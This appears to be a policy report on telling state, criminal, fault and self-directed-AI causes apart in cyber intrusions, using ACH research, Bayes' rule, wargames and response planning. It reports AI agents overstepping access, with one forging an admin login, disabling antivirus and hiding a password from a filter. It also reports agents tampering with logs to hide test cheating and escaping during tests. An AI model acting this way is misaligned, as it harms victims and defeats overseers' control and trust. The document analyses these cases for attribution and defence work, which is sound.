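In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), Heuer calls the method "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Few researchers have tested it, and their results are mostly disappointing. In an early test, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But it helped only people with no professional experience of analysis, and the study had just 24 participants.

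Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a more careful experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up.

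The best answer was a tribe called the Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 per cent) chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 per cent). Random guessing would have picked it 25 per cent of the time.

ACH did help with parts of the task. Of the trained analysts, 92 per cent identified all 12 facts as relevant, compared with 68 per cent of the untrained analysts. The trained analysts were also much more likely to consider how well each fact distinguished the tribes. But only 12 per cent of them used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52 per cent of the untrained analysts. A tribe's share of the population is a prior, and the shares in this experiment ranged from 5 to 45 per cent. Ignoring priors could do much more damage in a real investigation, where the prior for self-directed AI might be 1 per cent or less.

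Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, so the experiment tested the method as people use it in practice. Official guidance can also depart from Heuer's version. Dhami and colleagues note that a British defence handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each explanation and add up all the scores. A minister who hears that analysts "used ACH" should ask which version they used.

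Later experiments have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases with unreliable informants and vague words such as "likely". Those using ACH reasoned no more consistently than those using no particular method. They also tended to count evidence in a claim's favour when it gave the claim only a 50 per cent chance of being true, which should favour neither side.

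Karvetski and Mandel also cite Whitesmith (2019), who tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. The method did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

Otzipka and Volbert's study is relevant to investigators who work for one side. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's testimony as experts hired by the defence, the prosecution side or the court. The experts hired by the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the testimony than those hired by the prosecution side did, and ACH made no significant difference. If an AI company hired experts to work out whether its agent had attacked a ministry, an ACH matrix probably wouldn't make them neutral. The comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, so the result is mainly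 evidence against the matrix, not against considering alternatives.

The best reason to use ACH here may be that it prompts investigators to list the possible explanations, which none of these experiments tested. Dhami and colleagues gave their analysts all four tribes, and nearly everyone considered all of them. In a real investigation, analysts have to draw up the list themselves. Hugging Face assumed that a person had sent its AI intruder, perhaps because nobody had listed a runaway test as a possibility. A form with a column for self-directed AI might have helped, even if nobody added up the scores.

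### Correcting and pooling judgments

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found a more promising approach by examining the probabilities the same 50 British analysts gave for each tribe. The man could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. The totals averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other group. The ACH group was also slightly less accurate, though that difference could have been due to chance.

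The researchers then adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent, changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives a state 50 per cent, criminals 40, a fault 30 and self-directed AI 20, the total is 140, and taking 10 points off each leaves 40, 30, 20 and 10. In the experiment, this kind of correction reduced the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, though averaging the figures of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

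Some of this improvement is just noise removal, because the same treatment also made random numbers more accurate. But averaging real analysts' figures also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

Correcting probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent can wrongly rule out an unlikely explanation. If an analyst gives self-directed AI 1 per cent and the other three explanations 139 per cent between them, taking equal amounts off each would reduce the AI figure to zero. Dividing every figure by 1.4 would leave it at about 0.7 per cent. Averaging analysts' estimates cannot remove an error they all share. If all the analysts trained before 2026, they may all start with a figure for AI that is too low.

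### Adding a prior with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence. Analysts multiply each explanation's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation were true. They then divide each result by the total for all the explanations, so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In symbols, for an explanation H and evidence E:

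P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ the sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) over all the explanations Hᵢ

The table applies the rule to the break-in at the research agency. All its priors and likelihoods are invented to show the arithmetic. It leaves out the stolen password, which would mainly lower the probability of a fault.

| | State | Criminals | Fault | Self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
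| Likelihood of thousands of parallel actions at machine speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the first clue | 34% | 51% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Likelihood of taking only test files and asking no ransom | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after both clues | 18% | 11% | 0.6% | 71% |

For self-directed AI, multiplying the starting probability of 0.01 by the 0.6 probability that it would produce the first clue gives 0.006. The products for all four explanations add up to about 0.044, so the AI's share is about 14 per cent. The clue was 12 times as likely to come from a self-directed AI as from criminals, but criminals are still the leading suspects because their starting probability was so much higher. The second clue raises the AI's probability to 71 per cent.

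A more sceptical analyst might give self-directed AI a prior of 0.1 per cent and move the other 0.9 points to faults. With the same likelihoods, the probability of self-directed AI ends at about 20 per cent, and a state becomes the leading suspect at 49 per cent. Two analysts could agree about what every clue means and still give a minister different leading suspects. This disagreement would not show up in ACH, because both analysts would fill in the same matrix.

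The likelihoods can also go out of date, because machine speed becomes weaker evidence of a self-directed AI as more people direct AI agents of their own. The example assumes that only 5 per cent of state or criminal operations look like thousands of parallel actions. If wider use of AI agents raised that share to 30 per cent, the final probability of a self-directed AI would be 29 per cent instead of 71, even with the original prior of 1 per cent.

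Multiplying the likelihoods in this way also assumes that, once you know who was responsible, one clue does not make the other more or less likely. That could easily be wrong, because a state that used AI agents at this speed might be rehearsing, and would then be unusually likely to take only harmless files. If the second clue had a likelihood of 0.2 for a state that had already produced the first, the state and the self-directed AI would each have a probability of 46 per cent.

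Counting the same fact twice is a more obvious version of this error. An intruder running thousands of automated actions over a weekend would almost certainly work through the night, but analysts might still count the night work as a third clue. According to Karvetski and Mandel, an earlier experiment found that people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent, and that making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

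### Where a prior could come from

The list of known cases is the obvious starting point for a prior. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins during its own tests, and British government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Including Hugging Face and Medicare, there are roughly ten known break-ins at outside organisations, depending on whether one counts incidents or victims.

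OpenAI's 19 cases cover misbehaviour in general, which need not involve an intrusion. For example, agents swapped tips on DseWiki, a public wiki, which gave no government an unexplained intrusion to investigate. Analysts estimating a prior for intrusions should therefore leave out cases that didn't involve one.

The true number of incidents is probably higher than the known number. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the 27 incidents made public are the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. Victims may also miss an agent, as Services Australia apparently did, and possibly nobody is looking for agents that run on open-weight models.

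Disclosure could also make such incidents seem more common than they will be in future. OpenAI searched billions of old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, so a burst of announcements partly reflects the extra searching. Many of the cases may share a cause, such as the same model or a badly isolated test. If a company fixes that cause, next year's count could be much lower, though new models could raise it again.

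To turn a count into a prior, an investigator needs to divide it by the number of unexplained incidents, because the prior is how often such an incident turns out to be an AI run that went wrong. Dividing by the number of AI runs would give the rate at which runs go wrong, which would be tiny even if runs caused many incidents. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, five billion runs would produce 50 break-ins.

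Suppose a government had 2,000 unexplained intrusions in a year and eventually traced ten of them to self-directed AI. Its prior for AI causing the next one would be 0.5 per cent. If only 50 of the 2,000, including all ten AI cases, had involved thousands of actions at machine speed, the prior for another intrusion of that kind would be 20 per cent. Either prior is a reasonable starting point, but an analyst who starts from 20 per cent has already used the evidence about speed and would count it twice by adjusting for it again.

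No government has published figures like these. Until one does, a prior for self-directed AI will be a judgment informed by a few cases, and a range would be more honest than a single number. In the example above, a prior of 0.1 to 1 per cent gives a final probability of 20 to 71 per cent. That range is too wide to justify accusing anyone, but even 20 per cent is high enough to justify contacting the AI companies.

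The prior should also depend on the victim. An agency that holds test exercises or research data has something an agent might use for a task, whereas the controls of a sewage plant are less likely to help with one. The prior should reflect agents' current abilities. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in July 2025, experts said AI agents could complete software tasks of about an hour with a 50 per cent success rate. A prior based on those abilities would have been badly out of date by the Hugging Face intrusion a year later.

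### Tests with no instruction to attack

Experiments can show what agents will do in ordinary jobs. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security firm Irregular in March 2026, describes tests in which the firm built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave routine office work to agents based on publicly available models. None of the agents' instructions mentioned hacking.

In one test, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The date appeared only in a restricted report on the company's internal wiki. One agent managed the work and another did the research. When the researcher said it could not open the report, the manager claimed the board was furious and told it to exploit every vulnerability. The researcher read the wiki's source code, found a secret key a programmer had left there, and used it to forge an administrator's login. It then opened the report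 and answered the user's question.

The managing agent's instructions were not to take no for an answer and to have its researchers work creatively around obstacles. People write instructions like these to make agents more persistent, so an investigator should not dismiss the test as contrived. But the instructions make the result less spontaneous than the phrase "no instruction to attack" may suggest.

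The other two tests involved a malicious user. In one, the user asked an agent to download a file that was really malware. When the antivirus software blocked it, the agent found an administrator's password in a nearby script, switched the protection off and downloaded the file. In the other, the user asked for a social media post containing a password, and agents sometimes evaded the company's filter by hiding the password in invisible characters. The users wanted these results, so the incidents would count mostly as directed AI, although the agents chose the methods.

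Irregular does not report how many times it ran each test, so its results cannot be used to calculate a rate. It says that agents usually refused to post the password, and that they were very likely to stop when the antivirus software blocked the download. The tests do show that a self-directed intrusion can start inside the victim's own organisation. A ministry that uses AI agents should therefore consider them as a possible cause when someone or something opens a restricted file.

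Further tests with a published number of runs would help analysts set starting probabilities more than further anecdotes would. The UK AI Security Institute could report how often each model it tests leaves its permitted environment under stated conditions. Analysts would still have to estimate how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory.

### Self-directed does not mean hostile

The final 71 per cent in the example is the probability that no person ordered the break-in, whether or not the AI was working against the government. Suppose analysts think one self-directed intrusion in 50 is the work of a hostile AI. If hostile and non-hostile agents are equally likely to leave these clues, the probability of a hostile AI is only 1.4 per cent, and the probability of a non-hostile one is nearly 70 per cent. The figure for hostile AI should probably be even lower, because an agent that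 wanted to harm a government would have little reason to take only test exercises.

Many actions that look hostile are equally consistent with an ordinary task. MegaCorp's research agent broke into its own employer's system to answer an employee's question. OpenAI's models sometimes tampered with logs to hide cheating in tests, although such tampering might suggest a secret plan. Stealing passwords and evading security software are evidence of what an agent was willing to do, but only weak evidence of its goal.

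Evidence would support hostility only if an agent with its own aims were more likely to produce it than an agent trying to get a good score. Investigators could rerun the agent with the same access but a different task, or tell it that it has already passed. An agent that broke in to get a good score should then stop trying to get into the agency's network. If it kept trying whatever its task was, and gave up rewards to do so, the case for hostility would be much stronger. This method could still miss a hostile agent that recognised the test and behaved well.

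### Can anyone test the explanation?

One objection to the hostile-AI explanation is that it can be made to fit any evidence. A capable AI could work at full speed or slow down to imitate a person, and it could plant clues pointing to Russia or erase every clue. An explanation that fits every possible result cannot be tested, and investigators who accept it may stop looking for anyone else.

This is a good objection to a vague hypothesis about an AI that could do anything. Bayes' rule also penalises such a hypothesis, because the probabilities it assigns to all the possible results must add up to 1. Suppose an AI able to imitate anything would make an incident look like the work of a state, the work of criminals, a runaway test or a fault, each a quarter of the time, while a real state operation would look like one 70 per cent of the time. Evidence that resembles a state operation would then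 favour a state over the AI by almost three to one, in addition to the state's much higher prior.

Investigators can test a more specific hypothesis. If the agent escaped from a large AI company, the company should have records of a run that contacted the victim at the right time. Suppose that 80 per cent of self-directed agents run at companies investigators can ask, and that those companies' searches find a matching run nine times out of ten when there is one. If the searches found nothing, the probability of the AI explanation in the example would fall from 71 to about 41 per cent. It would not fall to zero, mainly because the agent might be running on somebody's private hardware.

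People can protect the state explanation with the same kind of excuse, by attributing any clue that doesn't fit to a false flag. A fairer method gives a state posing as a runaway AI its own probability. Suppose that probability is half a percentage point, taken from the state's original 30 per cent, and the imitation is perfect. After both clues, a real runaway has a probability of about 53 per cent and the impostor about 26, the same two-to-one ratio they started with. Evidence that the impostor can fake will not change that ratio, but a matching run in a developer's records would, because the impostor would also have had to break into the developer's systems to fake it.

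Analysts should write down what each explanation predicts before they see the results, so that nobody can reinterpret a failed prediction afterwards. Lemay and Leblanc's *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* similarly proposes repeating ACH during a cyber investigation and using it to look for evidence that would clearly disprove an explanation. Since the experiments give little reason to trust ACH's scores, this may be a better use of the matrix than choosing the most likely explanation.

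Investigators cannot rule out some versions of the AI explanation, such as an agent that ran on an unknown computer, left no records and copied a state's methods exactly. They have no evidence for these versions either, so the probability of each should stay close to its prior.

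## How long attribution takes and how a wrong answer misdirects the response

In five of the best-known cyberattacks since 2014, the United States took 25 to 233 days to formally accuse another state. Officials have to decide within days how to respond, often before anyone can tell whether a state, criminals or a runaway AI is responsible.

### From incident to accusation

The table shows the delay in those five cases and how long Australia took to name an OpenAI agent as the intruder in the Medicare portal.

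| Incident | Start of the count | Formal public attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, to North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017, to North Korea | 221 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, to Russia | 233 days |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021, to Russia | 123 days |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, to Russia | 75 days |
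| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 25 September 2026, to an OpenAI agent | At most 98 days |

The SolarWinds count starts when the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network-management software. Customers had been installing those updates since the spring, so attribution came more than a year after the first infections. Sony was the quickest case partly because the company noticed the attack at once. In the US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave Sony some of the credit for reporting the attack within hours.

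In each case, investigators took time to find out who was responsible, and officials took more time to decide to say so. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers and displayed ransom demands. According to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*, the Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the NSA blamed North Korea, and British officials did so publicly in October, but the White House waited until December. So analysts had an answer about a month after the attack, though perhaps not one they would have defended in public.

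Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said at a White House briefing that the United States had not been too slow to blame North Korea for WannaCry. He said a wrong accusation would have harmed the country's reputation and security more than a quick one would have helped. That was reasonable because the attack was over and, as Bossert admitted, there was little pressure left to apply to North Korea. The same view would be harder to defend if the attack were still spreading.

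The gap was clearer in the case of Viasat, an American satellite company whose service the Ukrainian military used. Russia attacked it an hour before invading Ukraine. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a BBC report from 25 March, 29 days after the attack, that officials believed Russia was responsible. The United States, the EU and Britain jointly accused Russia 46 days after that report, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Officials had long blamed Russia but lacked the evidence to say so publicly, according to The Ghana Report's *UK blames Russia for satellite internet hack at start of war*. They may have been unsure, or sure because of intelligence they could not publish.

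Diplomacy also affects the date of a public attribution. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya within hours of each other (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018), which suggests they had agreed on the timing. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned alleged Iranian hackers as part of a wider "economic D-Day" against Tehran (Starks, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of 'economic D-Day'*, 2026). The timing of such an announcement probably depends more on the pressure campaign than on when investigators finished their work.

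The table makes governments look faster at attribution than they are, because it includes only cases that ended in an accusation. France took ten years to blame Russian military intelligence for the attack on TV5Monde. But governments can say something useful before they assign blame. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reports that, after attacks in November 2026 on systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, officials said they saw no wider attack.

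### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what officials might do while the cause of an incident is still unknown. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had two turns. Players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

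In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to recommend a response.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have now established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

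In all four runs, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act quickly to stop China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

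The players thought these responses were incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for China's help with an emergency. The responses to terrorists and to an AI are easier to combine, since both need China's cooperation. A government that mistook one of those for the other could change course later, but one that wrongly mobilised against China might lose the partner it needed most.

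Fear of another attack made the problem worse. Players said uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them. Both concerns gave them reasons to act forcefully while they knew little about who was responsible.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an AI agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Players in all four runs wanted international cooperation on a runaway AI and saw value in setting up a back channel with China beforehand.

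The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former government officials. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues worked from notes of the discussions and do not report how many players favoured each response.

The designers also decided in advance that an AI was responsible, because they wanted to explore loss of control. The players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they were more likely to suspect an AI than officials facing an unexplained blackout would be. No run ended with China or terrorists as the culprit, so the exercises cannot show how well players would recover from wrongly suspecting an AI. The script also provided a firm answer after one week, much faster than in any case in the table.

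### Wargames with states as suspects

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three similar games in which the suspect was a state. At the end of each, it asked the players whether the United States was at war (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, 2025).

| Suspect | Target of the cyberattack | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Players who said "at war" |
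|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid in winter | A few | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government, another suspected activists who might be in Romania, and the NSA had not reached a view. This uncertainty made players slower and more cautious. Some wanted to be able to back down if the culprit turned out to be a criminal group. But others were ready to "jump the gun". Six of the ten players thought the country was at war with another state, even though that state might have had nothing to do with the blackout.

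The impatient players happened to be right because the script made Russia guilty, but they would have said the same things if it had made the activists guilty. In the China game, players were also responding to a blockade of Taiwan and an attack on military communications, so their vote does not show that they would go to war over a poisoned water supply alone.

Most players in all three games said the attacker's intent did not matter. Ignoring intent may be sensible when a state has killed thousands of people, but it would be a dangerous habit if a self-directed AI were responsible, because whether there was an enemy at all would then depend on whether anyone had ordered the attack.

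Three games are too few to separate the effect of doubt about the culprit from the effects of other factors. The attack with the clearest culprit was also the deadliest, and it came from the weakest opponent. Harding and colleagues want to run another 30 to 40 games that vary these factors one at a time. The Atlantic Council has published a warning that a poor scenario, unsuitable players or weak rules can each ruin a wargame.

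A player's account in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, describes a 2019 game at the US Naval War College in which the culprit was obvious. The government side launched a cyber counterstrike, carefully limited to send a message and comply with international law. This suggests that certainty about the culprit can help a government respond in proportion, although it is only one player's memory of one game.

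Officials can lose time even when they know who is behind an attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials knew from the scenario that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. They still spent time debating what kind of crisis they faced instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. They also depended on the developer's own account of its model, as real investigators did in 2026.

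An attacker may want this delay. In July 2026, CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise had members of Congress defend American transport in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played Beijing. It disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, then moved on to the software that schedules cargo. The aim was to slow the American deployment while leaders tried to work out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

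### A third party that provokes a war

During the Cold War, strategists worried about a "catalytic" war, in which a third party would trick two nuclear powers into fighting each other. AI could make such a trick easier. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents attacked test networks in the style of known state hacking groups. It argues that anyone with access to a capable model could now impersonate those groups, and that attackers who use similar AI agents will look more alike.

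A terrorist group might use this to attack American ports in the style of Chinese military hackers during a dispute over Taiwan. If officials reacted as RAND's players did, the United States would prepare to fight China and the terrorists would face much less pressure. The same mistake could happen without any deliberate deception. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes one operation Anthropic disrupted, a workshop for hacking tools run by Chinese undergraduates. A victim who traced the tools to China could easily have blamed the Chinese government.

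Fooling an intelligence service is harder than *Synthetic APTs* implies. Copying a group's published methods does not reproduce its servers, its mistakes or its officers' private messages, and intelligence agencies may have access to all three. Kaspersky exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery because the attackers had missed some details. But a forgery succeeds if it lasts until the victim retaliates, as it would if the president acted after three days and analysts needed two months to disprove it.

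*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that confident attribution will become impossible and that hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one. "Impossible" is too strong, since developers' records identified the culprits in 2026 with little room for doubt. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, but suggests that being able to deny involvement may hold some states back from escalating. The planted evidence in the TV5Monde and Winter Olympics attacks did not start a war, perhaps because nobody had to retaliate before the investigations were finished.

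### What each mistake costs

How sure officials need to be depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of acting against a guilty suspect and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If hitting an innocent state would do nine times as much harm as hitting a guilty one would do good, officials should be more than 90 per cent sure that a state is guilty before they retaliate. It makes sense to ask an AI company once the chance of a useful reply is above 1 per cent, if such a reply would do 99 times as much good as a wasted enquiry would do harm.

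Retaliating against an innocent state is probably the most damaging mistake. That state may hit back, and the retaliation may break international law. The real culprit also remains free to act. If the culprit is a runaway AI, the victim may have lost the help of a government that could have switched off some of the computers the AI was using.

If officials blame criminals for the work of a self-directed AI, police will lose time looking for a person to arrest, a forum where someone is selling the data, or an account that receives ransoms, when none of these may exist. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when, on 19 July 2026, agents in another OpenAI test began attacking the company's own research computers. The delay did limited damage because OpenAI could still stop the tests. Delay would be more dangerous if an agent copied itself. If the number of infected machines doubled every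 day, a week of searching for a gang would leave 128 times as many to clean up.

Blaming an AI for an ordinary fault could lead officials to shut down systems that work. For example, a health ministry might disconnect every AI system in the country's hospitals after a corrupted database causes one hospital's booking software to fail. The bookings would still be lost, and doctors would also lose the tools that read scans. RAND's players knew that emergency shutdowns would have serious social and economic effects, but they could not estimate those effects. An adversary might hope for an overreaction. In the Red Kraken scenario, Beijing would gain just as much if Washington closed its own ports for three days.

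### When a state blames its own AI

A state that has carried out an attack could claim that one of its AI systems had escaped. States have used similar disguises before. The NotPetya cyberattack looked like ransomware, and the British Foreign Office said that it had "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise" although its main purpose was to disrupt Ukraine, according to Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The United States took nearly eight months to blame Russia formally. A claim about a runaway AI might be harder to disprove because people now know that such accidents happen.

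*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between the state whose system carried out an operation, whoever deployed the system and whoever ordered the deployment. Proving one of these does not prove the others. The distinction helps in analyzing a state's claim that its own AI was to blame. The state would admit to owning the system, and perhaps to deploying it, but would deny ordering the attack.

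The excuse would probably work better in public than in court, since a state is generally responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their orders. It might still divide the victim's allies or delay sanctions. A more careful government would say the agent had escaped from a private company, which would make the legal case against the state much weaker.

The victim can ask for proof, as the United States would in response to Elbonia's claim about its navy captain. A state that really had lost control of an agent should be willing to stop it, warn other possible victims and let outsiders examine its instructions and records. The state would also be more believable if it had spoken up before anyone accused it, as OpenAI did in Australia. Investigators should check whether any stolen files reached the state's intelligence service.

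A victim government may have good reasons to accept another state's doubtful excuse that it lost control of an AI agent. Accepting the excuse lets the other state end an operation without admitting guilt, which could be better than a war. The victim could accept it on condition that the other state pays for the damage and shows that it has fixed the problem. The excuse would be much less convincing if the same state lost control of another agent a few months later and that agent attacked the same ministry.

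### Measures that do not depend on the culprit

WannaCry is a clear example of a response that did not depend on attribution. On the first day, the Department of Homeland Security brought more than 30 companies into its calls and worked with the FBI through the night on a public alert explaining how to stop the malware. A programmer found and used a kill switch, a feature of the malware that could stop it from spreading. The White House did not announce North Korea's role for another seven months.

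RAND's players listed three such no-regret measures: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might have been compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Each is useful against a state, a criminal or an AI. Their value is less clear if the cause is an ordinary fault, and any of them can be done badly.

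Strengthening defences is the safest choice, and the companies in the Naval War College game did so before deciding whether the first attacks were isolated or the start of something bigger. But a rush to install security updates, one of the least controversial defensive measures, probably caused the outages of November 2026. An agency should test an update on a few machines first and keep a way to undo it. Openly putting military systems on alert carries a different risk, because another state might think the United States was preparing to attack.

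Isolating a data centre can cut off an intruder while keeping the evidence, if staff disconnect the network but leave the machines running. It also cuts off every legitimate customer. RAND's players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. That list would be little help to someone with ten minutes to choose between two data centres. It would also be little help if the data centre were in another country or the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

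Planning how to disable robots and vehicles takes few resources, but carrying out the plan could strand ambulances and stop food deliveries. Players thought the government would struggle to shut such systems down. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an intruder could block a command sent over the network. Others raised concerns about civil rights and security, and hackers might also be able to use the switches.

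Preparation before a crisis is easier to justify. CSIS recommends that federal contracts require backups nobody can alter, tested ways to restore an earlier version of an AI model, and procedures for continuing by hand. A port that can still schedule ships on paper is better off whether its software fails because of Chinese hackers, a runaway agent or a bad update. The back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted is also worth setting up beforehand. American officials could use it to ask for help without deciding who was guilty, though they would have to avoid revealing which systems were weak.

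These measures give a government more time, but a president still has to decide whether to mobilise the navy, impose sanctions or share secret information with China. The measures also do not establish when it is safe to turn a system back on, as OpenAI found when it resumed its tests in July 2026. They could fail to stop an AI that had spread around the world, which would leave only far more destructive options.

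*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of these: shutting down the internet, releasing another AI to hunt the rogue one, and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers all three unreliable. The internet has too many separate routes to shut down easily, and the hunting AI might itself get out of control. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 detonations, and ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside.

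Other nuclear powers would also see those detonations as the start of a nuclear attack, unless the United States had convinced them beforehand that it was fighting an AI. That would be very hard if American officials had spent the previous week blaming one of them for the incident.
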